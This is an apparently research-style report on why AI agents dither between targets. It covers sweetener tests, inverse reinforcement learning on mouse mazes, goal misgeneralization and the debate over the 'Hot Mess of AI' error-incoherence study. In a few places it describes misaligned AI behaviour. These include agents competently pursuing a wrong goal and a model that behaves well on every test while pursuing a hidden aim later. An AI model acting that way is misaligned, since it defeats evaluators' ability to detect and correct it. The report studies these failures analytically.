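*Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) describes the same pattern using A+ and B+, sweetened versions of options A and B. Someone has no preference between A and B, prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, yet has no preference between A+ and B or between A and B+. Hare adds that this attitude may be turbulent, a kind of "tortured ambivalence".

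Philosophers disagree about how A and B are related in such cases. Chang argues for a fourth relation, "on a par", besides better, worse and equal. Others hold that the options have an order the person doesn't know, or that "better" is too vague to settle the matter. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, Chang (2013) calls values incommensurable if no common unit measures them, though one may still be better than the other. Two things are incomparable if no such relation holds between them. An observer of an agent sees only that a small bonus fails to settle the choice, so this report uses "incomparable" for any pair that behaves this way.

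Raising the reward for one target has no effect on a frozen policy, because it no longer learns from reward. The sweetener, a small improvement to one target, has to be something the agent can perceive, such as a second fruit beside the first or, for a language model, an extra benefit in one option's description. The observer first checks that the agent picks A+, the sweetened version of A, over A itself, then offers A+ against B and B+ against A. Brown and Young's scores would be a convenient source of sweeteners because they show which objects an agent slightly prefers.

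If the agent was stuck on a value tie, A+ should now win, as long as the bonus is larger than the errors in the estimates. A stochastic agent's choices would instead shift gradually as the bonus grows. If the bonus raises the share of one target from 50% to 55%, an experiment with 100 trials has only about a one in six chance of detecting the shift at the 5% significance level. Raising that chance to four in five takes about 780 trials. Finding no shift in a short experiment is therefore weak evidence that the options are incomparable.

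When influences compete, the effect of a bonus depends on how the agent combines them. If it adds them on one scale, a bonus tips a balanced total just as it breaks a tie. Suppose instead that it moves towards a target only when both influences favour that target. One influence gives A a score of 5 and B a score of 1, and the other gives the reverse. Raising both of A's scores by 1 gives A+, with scores of 6 and 2. Both influences favour A+ over A, but the second still favours B over A+ by 5 to 2, so the agent stays where it is. It shows Hare's pattern until the bonus exceeds 4.

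An agent that sums separately learned values can also ignore a bonus, even though all its values are on one scale. In the two-goal case that Laroche and colleagues analysed, with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the agent stays put as long as

$$\gamma > \frac{r_1}{r_1 + r_2} \quad \text{and} \quad \gamma > \frac{r_2}{r_1 + r_2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent stays until one reward is more than nine times the other, and with $\gamma = 0.95$, until it is more than 19 times the other.

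A switching margin produces a similar result in an agent that has already picked a target, because the agent ignores any bonus smaller than the margin. To rule this out, the observer can run the test twice, once with the agent committed to A and once with it committed to B. If a margin is the cause, the agent keeps its initial target in both runs.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents designed as optimisers cannot identify options as incomparable (the paper's word is "incommensurable"). An agent that combines its objectives into one number can only find that one option scores higher or that they are equal. The main alternative, Pareto optimisation, keeps every option that cannot be improved on one objective without a loss on another. A Pareto agent would keep both a cheaper holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings, whether the traveller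 found them equal, found them incomparable or clearly preferred one. If Wang is right, when an agent with a single score ignores a sweetener, the cause is noise, a margin or a fault in how it adds up its values.

### Small bonuses and language models

Wang treats language models separately because they can weigh several objectives in words and say that a choice is hard. Researchers have run experiments on them that are close to the small-bonus test, but not the test itself.

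*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B a description of someone's preferences and asked them to compare bundles of items. The preferences did not settle 60 of the comparisons, while in 60 matched comparisons one bundle was clearly better. Both models got every matched comparison right, but they almost never answered "can't decide" when that was correct. Rewriting the preferences in ordinary prose made no difference. The models were reasoning about someone else's preferences, so the result is only weak evidence about their own. It does suggest that a model's verdict on whether two options are comparable is unreliable, and that an observer should rely on what the model chooses instead.

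*Mind the Gap* (2026) let models answer moral dilemmas with "Equal" or "Depends" instead of picking an action. "Equal" roughly corresponds to a tie and "Depends" to an incomparable pair, but the study treated both as neutral and left them out of its rankings. Adding a small bonus to one action could test whether models' answers reflect this distinction. If they do, a model should pick the improved action in dilemmas where it had answered "Equal", but still pick neither action in many where it had answered "Depends".

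The inference from a small bonus also depends on transitivity, meaning that an agent that prefers A+ to A and rates A equal to B also prefers A+ to B. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested this by offering models pairs of moral violations and reading the probability of each choice from the first token of the reply. Most sets of choices gave weak or unstable orderings. People are not reliably transitive either. In one set of experiments, a significant majority violated transitivity in hard cases like Raz's. When an agent's ordering is unstable, a small bonus that fails to settle the choice may show only that the agent has no consistent ranking.

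Intransitive preferences could also cause switching directly. An agent that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X could walk from one target to the next forever. It would be decisive at every step, and a small bonus on one target wouldn't stop the switching.

A model's preferences may also resemble the two-influence example more than a single scale, which would fit the claim in the title of *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026).

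### Fitting a reward to the path

An observer who has only recordings can still compare models of the behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward that would explain what an agent did. The usual version assumes that this reward never changes.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, dropped that assumption. They used recordings of two groups of ten mice that spent seven hours in the dark in a labyrinth with 127 nodes. At each node, a mouse could stay, go left, go right or turn back. One group was thirsty and could get water at the end of one passage. The model gives each place $s$ a reward at time $t$ of

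$$r_t(s) = \sum_k \alpha_{k,t}\, u_k(s)$$

where $u_k$ is a *goal map*, which assigns a fixed reward to every place, and $\alpha_{k,t}$ is the current weight of that map. The weights drift a little at each step. For the thirsty mice, the method found a "water" map and a "home" map, and for the other group it found an "explore" map.

Later models replace the slow drift with distinct switches. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) fits several rewards and assumes the animal switches between them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke et al., 2025) added the animal's past choices and found that this predicted behaviour better than models without history. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) also learns how far back the history matters. On held-out data from the thirsty mice, it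 scored −0.65, compared with −0.73 for Ke et al.'s method. If these are natural logarithms per move, the newer model gave the mouse's actual move a probability of about 52% on average, and the older one about 48%.

Three intentions were enough for that model: seeking water, going home and exploring. While exploring, the mice had no dominant target, so someone who saw only their path might call them undecided. The mice could drink at most once every 90 seconds, so they had good reason to leave the water and come back.

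However, these models can also score well on an undecided agent. In the T-shaped maze, the agent that alternates between the arms, going three steps into each, repeats a cycle of 12 moves. Ten of these start from squares that it leaves in both directions equally often, and the other two start from the squares where it always turns back. A model with one fixed reward and no memory can't predict those ten moves better than chance, so its loss averages at least 10/12, or 0.83, bits per move. A model with two goal maps whose weights alternate could predict nearly every move. So could a rule that doesn't involve reward, which is to keep going and turn back on the third square of each arm.

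This is a case of a standing objection to the method, that almost any behaviour looks purposeful under some reward. If the observer assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the agent did at each moment and 0 to everything else, the agent's path is the best possible, even if it spent the episode pushing against a wall. A reward of zero everywhere also makes any path optimal, because all behaviours then score the same.

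Ashwood and colleagues' model avoids the zero reward by assuming that an agent chooses better moves more often, so a zero reward would predict random moves. The model also limits which rewards can be fitted. They tested the method on simulated agents in a 5-by-5 grid over 50 steps. A separate reward for every square at every step would need 1,250 numbers, while two goal maps and their weights need 150. From 200 simulated paths, the method recovered the rewards that had produced them, except for a constant that has no effect on the agent's choices.

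The assumption that the weights drift slowly is the most useful constraint for studying indecision. In the simulation, each weight changed by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.09 per step. To explain the reversing agent, the weights would have to swing every six steps. A change of 1 in that time is more than four and a half standard deviations, so under a model that assumes slow drift, it would be very unlikely that the agent is simply changing its mind. Models that allow sudden switches would count less strongly against that explanation.

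The fitted reward can also be tested on new data. Ashwood and colleagues did this by comparing their model with random moves and with two fixed-reward methods on paths left out of the fit. This guards against fitting noise, but new paths from the same maze would contain the same loop, which is easy to predict. Random moves are also a poor model of an agent without a reward. A habit such as "turn back on the third square" is a fairer comparison, and testing against it can help to show whether an agent has a goal at all. If someone lengthens the arms or takes the ball away, the habit predicts the same turning points, while a reward tied to the ball predicts a different path.

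A reward that fits one kind of choice well may not govern an agent's other behaviour, so it matters to test it on something new. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a utility, a number for how much a model favours an outcome, to language models' choices between outcomes such as saving 60 people or 60 giraffes. Blind judges then compared work the models had produced on the high-utility and low-utility sides of 8,400 pairs. Work on the high-utility side was not generally better, although the gaps in fitted utility were often large. More than half of the comparisons were ties, so the judges could have missed a small effect.

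### Three reported cases

Pac-Boy, which stayed in the middle of the maze while its advisors disagreed, fits the column for competing influences. Laroche and colleagues argue that randomness would not free it, but they did not test random moves as a remedy. The remedies that worked, a lower discount factor and empathic planning, both change how the agent values its options.

Their formulas give predictions for two other rows. In the three-fruit example, with $\gamma = 0.9$, removing the western fruit makes staying worth 1.62 and a step towards either of the others 1.629, so Pac-Boy leaves. Once it is one square from the northern fruit, eating is worth 1.656 and going back 1.62, so it eats. With all three fruits present, a small bonus on the northern fruit would not make Pac-Boy move, because that fruit has to be worth more than 1.8 before Pac-Boy steps towards it. If the cause were an exact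 tie, any bonus would break it.

Banning repeated actions only partly helped the fast model Jev. In ALFWorld, Jev got stuck in a loop in all 30 tasks it failed. When Yu and colleagues replaced the repeated action with Jev's next choice, it solved 15 more tasks. This partial gain fits what the table predicts for a mixture of causes, with easily broken loops in some tasks and no workable plan in others. Forgetting is an unlikely cause, because Jev already had its full history.

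When the language model briefly took control, it was acting in Jev's place, so those periods don't test what Jev would do with more time to compute. An easier check would be to compare Jev's two highest action scores just before each loop. A narrow gap would support the value-tie explanation, and a wide gap would mean that Jev clearly preferred the action that kept failing.

The agent that collects keys in Heist fits the table least well because it wasn't undecided. The offset that redirected it changed a whole layer, so this result does not show that the network represents each key separately. Zeroing activations in parts of the maze came closer to editing single targets. But when the researchers shuffled the items among the arms, the agent avoided the zeroed regions whatever lay in them, so the edit acted on places rather than on particular keys.

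The same experiment could test whether competing influences make an agent dither. The agent goes to the blue key with no offset and to the green key with the full offset, so at some offset in between it should be about equally likely to take either. If it walks straight to one key at that offset, near-equal influences are not enough to cause indecision in this agent. If it starts to turn back halfway, that would be the table's first tested case of an edit that makes a decisive agent undecided.

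## How does indecision differ from pursuing one wrong goal?

When someone moves the ball to the right arm of the T-shaped maze, an agent that walks straight to the empty left end misses it, and so does an agent that goes back and forth until time runs out. The first agent shows goal misgeneralization, because it moves competently towards the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues formally defined that failure, and their definition can also be applied to the agent that never arrives.

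### Agents and devices

The definition uses an idea from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). An observer can describe a system as a *device*, by giving the rule that turns its inputs into actions, or as an *agent*, by naming a goal and assuming that the system acts to reach it, perhaps with some mistakes. "Agent" is narrower here than usual, because a trained policy can turn out to be a device. A thermostat fits both descriptions about equally well, since "heat when it is colder than the setting" is as simple as "keep the room close to the setting". A Go-playing network is far easier to describe by its goal of winning than by its weights.

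To choose between the descriptions, the observer works out how probable the system's path $\tau$ would be under each:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R \eta_{\text{agt}}(R)\, p(\tau \mid R) \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d \eta_{\text{dev}}(d)\, p(\tau \mid d)$$

Here $R$ is a possible goal, written as a reward function, $d$ is a possible device, and each $\eta$ is a weight for how plausible that goal or device seemed beforehand. Langosco and colleagues define a policy as undergoing goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward off-distribution and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is higher than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average over the paths it takes there. If it earns little reward and $p_{\text{dev}}$ is higher, it has a capability failure.

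Orseau and colleagues tried the idea in a small grid with four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the balloons, and the possible devices reacted only to the cell in front and the last move. When a triangle went straight to a balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. Another triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away and still clearly counted as an agent, so even an inefficient path can be evidence of a goal. A triangle that ran in circles for 25 steps counted as a device. One that moved at random for 100 steps also counted as a device, but with a probability of only 92%, because neither description predicts random moves well.

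Langosco and colleagues ran a similar calculation in another grid. They found a 99.99% probability that a policy was an agent if it kept going to the place where its goal had been in training, and a 7% probability if it had memorised one path and moved at random elsewhere. They did not repeat the calculation for CoinRun or their other games. They acknowledge that it quickly becomes intractable in larger environments and that sensible prior weights for goals are hard to choose.

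### Ten moves left and right

Suppose an observer records an agent making ten moves in a corridor with a target at each end, alternating left and right, starting with left. The table shows how probable this sequence is under four models.

| Model | Probability of the ten moves |
|---|---|
| Heads for one fixed end with probability 0.9 on each move | 0.0000059 |
| Tosses a coin on each move | 0.00098 |
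| Reverses its last move with probability 0.9 | 0.19 |
| Swaps its goal after every move and heads for the current goal with probability 0.9 | 0.17 |

A fixed goal at either end assigns the ten moves a probability of $0.9^5 \times 0.1^5$, because five of them go the wrong way. The coin-tosser assigns them $0.5^{10}$. The reversing rule assigns them $0.5 \times 0.9^9$, because it has to guess the first move but predicts the other nine well. This rule is a device, since it refers only to the last move. Both the coin-tosser and the reversing rule fit better than a fixed goal, so an observer who considers only fixed goals would classify the policy as a capability failure.

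The observer thought of the reversing rule after seeing the moves, which gives it an advantage. But the rule makes those moves about 200 times as probable as the coin-tosser does, so the observer would remain undecided only if they had thought the coin-tosser about 200 times as likely beforehand.

The reversing rule's success does not show that the policy has no goals. A model that swaps goals after every move gives the observed alternation almost the same probability, and the rule stays ahead by a factor of only about 1.1 however long the alternation continues. Moving a target would be more informative, just as it helps to distinguish a habit from a fitted reward.

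The verdict therefore depends on which goals the observer allows. Orseau and colleagues let an agent change its goal with probability $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$, so changes become rarer over time. For a triangle that headed for one balloon and then switched to another, the agent description was far more probable than the device description when switching was allowed, but less probable when it was not. An agent that switches constantly still gets a low probability under this rule. The ten moves have a probability of about 0.00002, roughly a fiftieth of the coin-tosser's.

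### How the two failures compare

| | Undecided agent | Agent with one wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| Progress over time | It approaches a target and then retreats, or stays put | It gets steadily closer to the wrong target |
| Response when someone removes the intended target | It settles on the other target | It carries on as before |
| Skills | Intact, since it can reach either target alone | Intact |
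| Harm | Wasted time and accidents | Whatever the wrong goal leads to |

An agent pursuing one wrong goal can look indecisive to an observer who measures its progress without knowing that goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and rewarded it for opening chests, each of which used up a key. They then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. In those episodes it was pursuing a single target that it could never reach, but an observer who measured net progress might think it was hovering, since it got nowhere while there were still chests to open.

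Indecision can also be mistaken for pursuit of a wrong goal. If the list of possible goals includes every square, as it did in the grid that Langosco and colleagues used, "be in the centre" explains Pac-Boy's long stay in the middle of his maze, and the formal definition could count him as an agent with a wrong goal. Removing a target would distinguish the two cases. In the three-fruit example, Pac-Boy leaves his square once the western fruit is gone, whereas an agent whose goal was to be on that square would stay.

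Changing a suspected target can also correct the observer's idea of what the agent is pursuing. In CoinRun, the agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, so the wall was not its target.

This agent has an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and its estimates hardly changed when the coin was missing. The actor and critic had therefore learned different targets, yet the agent did not waver, because only the actor chooses its moves. So conflicting targets inside a trained system cause indecision only if they affect the same choice.

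Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than capability failure, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas the only risk from capability failure is accidents due to incompetence. An undecided agent poses the second kind of risk, since it completes nothing, including harmful tasks that would take sustained effort.

A wandering agent can still make an irreversible mistake by accident. If each new step carries a 1% risk of one, the total risk is about 6% for a six-step route and about 63% for 100 steps of wandering. An agent that repeats the same harmless action runs much less risk because it is not trying anything new.

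When the fast model Jev played Yu and colleagues' cooking games alone, it lost three of 100 games through an irreversible mistake and ran out of steps in 43. Their counts imply that only one of the three lost games contained a loop. That game shows that a looping agent can do permanent damage, but one game is little evidence of how often this happens.

Watching for loops did not protect against irreversible mistakes. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash each won all 100 games when they chose every move. When Jev chose the moves and either model stepped in only after a loop, 83 games succeeded. In all 17 failures, Jev made an irreversible mistake before the stronger model could prevent it. Yu and colleagues suggest adding a check before irreversible actions.

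### Does training remove dithering?

If training removes indecision but leaves wrong goals in place, more capable agents should increasingly show only the more dangerous of the two failures. A common argument for expecting this has four premises:

1. Dithering costs reward.
2. Training makes behaviour that costs reward less common.
3. Longer and harder tasks leave more room for dithering, so training on them removes more of it.
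4. An agent that no longer dithers acts consistently for one goal.

Commenters on a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, defend versions of this argument. One says that solving a new problem through a long chain of steps requires coherence throughout, and that AI companies are explicitly training for this. Another imagines a capable agent that picks its objective at random. If it loses track of its pick, it may choose a different objective the next day and flail about despite its ability, so the commenter expects skill and inconsistency to be hard to combine.

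An agent that dithers endlessly forfeits the reward, so training tends to remove that behavior. But some delays, like the Sokoban network's pacing, gain at least as much reward as they lose, and a single wrong step loses very little when two targets are almost equally good. Training has little reason to remove either.

The second premise holds only for dithering that occurs during training. The agent in the T-shaped maze always found the ball in the left arm, so training never penalised it for hovering between the ball and the left end. Even if such a conflict had come up in one training episode in 10,000, and dithering there had lost a reward of 1, the average loss would have been 0.0001 per episode, which noise in training could easily hide.

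Wrong goals survive training for the same reason, and a small change in the training levels can make them less likely. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the CoinRun training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue the coin in testing. An equivalent test for indecision would put two competing targets in a small share of the training mazes and reward the agent for reaching one of them.

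Longer tasks give training more chances to penalise lost plans and pointless repetition, as the third premise requires. But they also bring an agent to more decision points, some unlike any it has met before. The premise therefore supports the claim that agents will behave more steadily on familiar kinds of task, but it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because an agent can be decisive without having just one goal. If two influences are active in different contexts, as shard theory proposes, both can survive training without a harmful conflict. An agent can also pursue a list of targets in a fixed order, as the key-collecting agent in Heist seems to, or follow a rule such as "when in doubt, go left". Another commenter on the LessWrong post points out that Google is more capable now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but is probably less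 coherent.

That commenter suggests separating *relative coherence*, how well a system's parts work together compared with how well they could, from *absolute coherence*, the ability to combine many things for a task. An unresolved conflict between two influences is a failure of relative coherence. Training on long tasks plausibly increases absolute coherence, but it doesn't necessarily increase relative coherence.

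### Consistent and inconsistent errors

The study that the LessWrong post criticises tried to measure which kind of failure is more common. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, had language models attempt the same task many times and split their errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the average attempt is from the right result, and variance is how much the attempts differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

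For coding, Hägele and colleagues used SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and a set of unit tests checks the result. Suppose the model passes one of these tests with probability $p$. Its error is then $1-p$, its squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$, so the error-incoherence is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p$$

If a model passes a test in nine attempts out of ten, 90% of its error is inconsistent, whereas if it always fails, its error is entirely consistent.

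The researchers usually ran at least 30 attempts per question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, whose largest model had 32 billion parameters, on coding and on questions about science, general knowledge and safety. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact levels may not apply to current ones.

Error-incoherence rose in every setting as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Part of this rise comes from difficulty, because models reason for longer on harder questions. Hägele and colleagues therefore also split the attempts at each question or coding task into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

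Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. They also trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance. The researchers interpret this as networks learning the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it over many steps.

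Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, they believe their models' training targets were essentially right for the tasks studied. When a training target is wrong, as with a mislabelled maths problem, they expect consistent error to dominate as models improve.

The result is weak evidence about indecision, because it compares whole attempts. In the T-shaped maze, an agent that tosses a coin at the start and walks straight to one end finds the ball half the time. Its error-incoherence is 0.5, though it never hesitates. An agent that goes back and forth until time runs out in every episode has an error-incoherence of 0, because it fails in the same way each time. One of the researchers replied to the post that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. The researcher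 added that consistency within a single transcript is a separate question, which the team did not study.

The post makes three main criticisms. The first is that the word "incoherence" invites readers to confuse a share of error with the word's ordinary meaning. The second is that in most comparisons of model size, coherence stayed the same or increased with size. Among the Gemma3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest. The third uses the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. At least 99.9% of its error would be inconsistent, but the post argues that the model could still pursue a goal against people's interests.

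Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, replied that this would still be a better position, because the model's bad behaviour would be less consistent across copies and over time. He also argued that a model with a hidden aim would show up as consistent error. That is true only if the tests give the model a reason to act on the aim. A model that behaves well on every test question and pursues something else later would have low error on the tests, however that error divides between consistent and inconsistent mistakes. The researchers accepted that some of their writing overstated the implications. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" throughout, but it keeps the conclusion about industrial accidents.

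A commenter objected that the main result is obvious, since harder tasks produce more random mistakes and there is no reason for consistent mistakes to increase with them. Whether this explanation holds depends on the mix of errors. If a model always fails one unit test and passes another 99% of the time, its error-incoherence is about 0.01. If a harder task lowers that 99% to 50%, error-incoherence rises to 0.17. But if the second test is the only one, the same drop lowers error-incoherence from 0.99 to 0.50. An increase in ordinary mistakes could therefore produce the result without any change in how the model pursues goals, though it would not always do so. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* likewise argues that the experiments do not settle the conclusion, because a plausible explanation unrelated to the models themselves would fit the results.

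*The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes*, also on LessWrong, proposes looking for the causes of failures, which may be that a model loses track of information it read earlier, fails to look for information it needs, or has conflicting values. The post suggests repeating failed runs with the lost information restored just before the decision, then with a prompt or tool for asking questions. Failures that persist after both changes would point to the model's values. Its author expects lost information to explain most failures in long runs but has not run the tests. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with summarised histories, restoring one record removed most repeats, which suggests the prediction is at least plausible for loops.

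### What happens when someone forces a choice

Designers can make an undecided agent commit by adding a switching margin, a memory of its current target or a ban on repeated actions. These remedies affect whether the agent settles on a target, but they do not ensure that the target is the right one.

Suppose the undecided agent in the T-shaped maze gains a memory that makes it keep to its first choice, and it happens to step left. It then walks straight to the empty left end. In a maze with a few corners, the formal definition would probably class this path as goal-directed. The failure has changed from apparent incompetence to goal misgeneralization, although the agent's learned tendencies are the same.

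Committing to one answer by combining several attempts can leave a model with mostly consistent errors. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging a model's answers reduced variance, the inconsistent part of its error, in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, but left bias, the consistent part, unchanged. If half of a model's error is variance, averaging 32 answers reduces variance to about 3% of the remaining error. A majority vote can even make errors more frequent. If a model chooses between two answers and is right in 40% of attempts, the majority of 11 independent attempts is right only about 25% of the time.

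The effect of a rule such as "keep the first answer" depends on why the model switches between answers. In the host-name example, the model returned to its first choice, so the rule would have saved time without changing the outcome. In answer thrashing, the first word is typically wrong but the model usually reaches the right answer, so the rule would turn many right answers into wrong ones.

Whether to force a choice depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose that an undecided agent gains nothing, that the right target is worth $G$ and that the wrong one causes a loss of $L$. If the agent would settle on the right target with probability $q$, forcing a choice pays on average only if

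$$q > \frac{L}{G + L}$$

If a wrong choice loses as much as a right one gains, the probability $q$ of choosing correctly has to be above one half for the agent to gain on average by choosing. If a wrong choice loses nine times as much, $q$ has to be above 90%.

As a rough example, Yu and colleagues' ban on repeated actions added 12 wins and 10 irreversible losses in the cooking games. If these all came from games that would otherwise have run out of steps, $q$ was about 0.55. The ban was then worthwhile only if, compared with leaving a game unfinished, ruining it was less than 1.2 times as bad as winning it was good. That condition probably holds in a cooking game, but not for an agent that can delete files or send payments. Such an agent could instead stop when it detects that it is wavering and ask a person which target to pursue.
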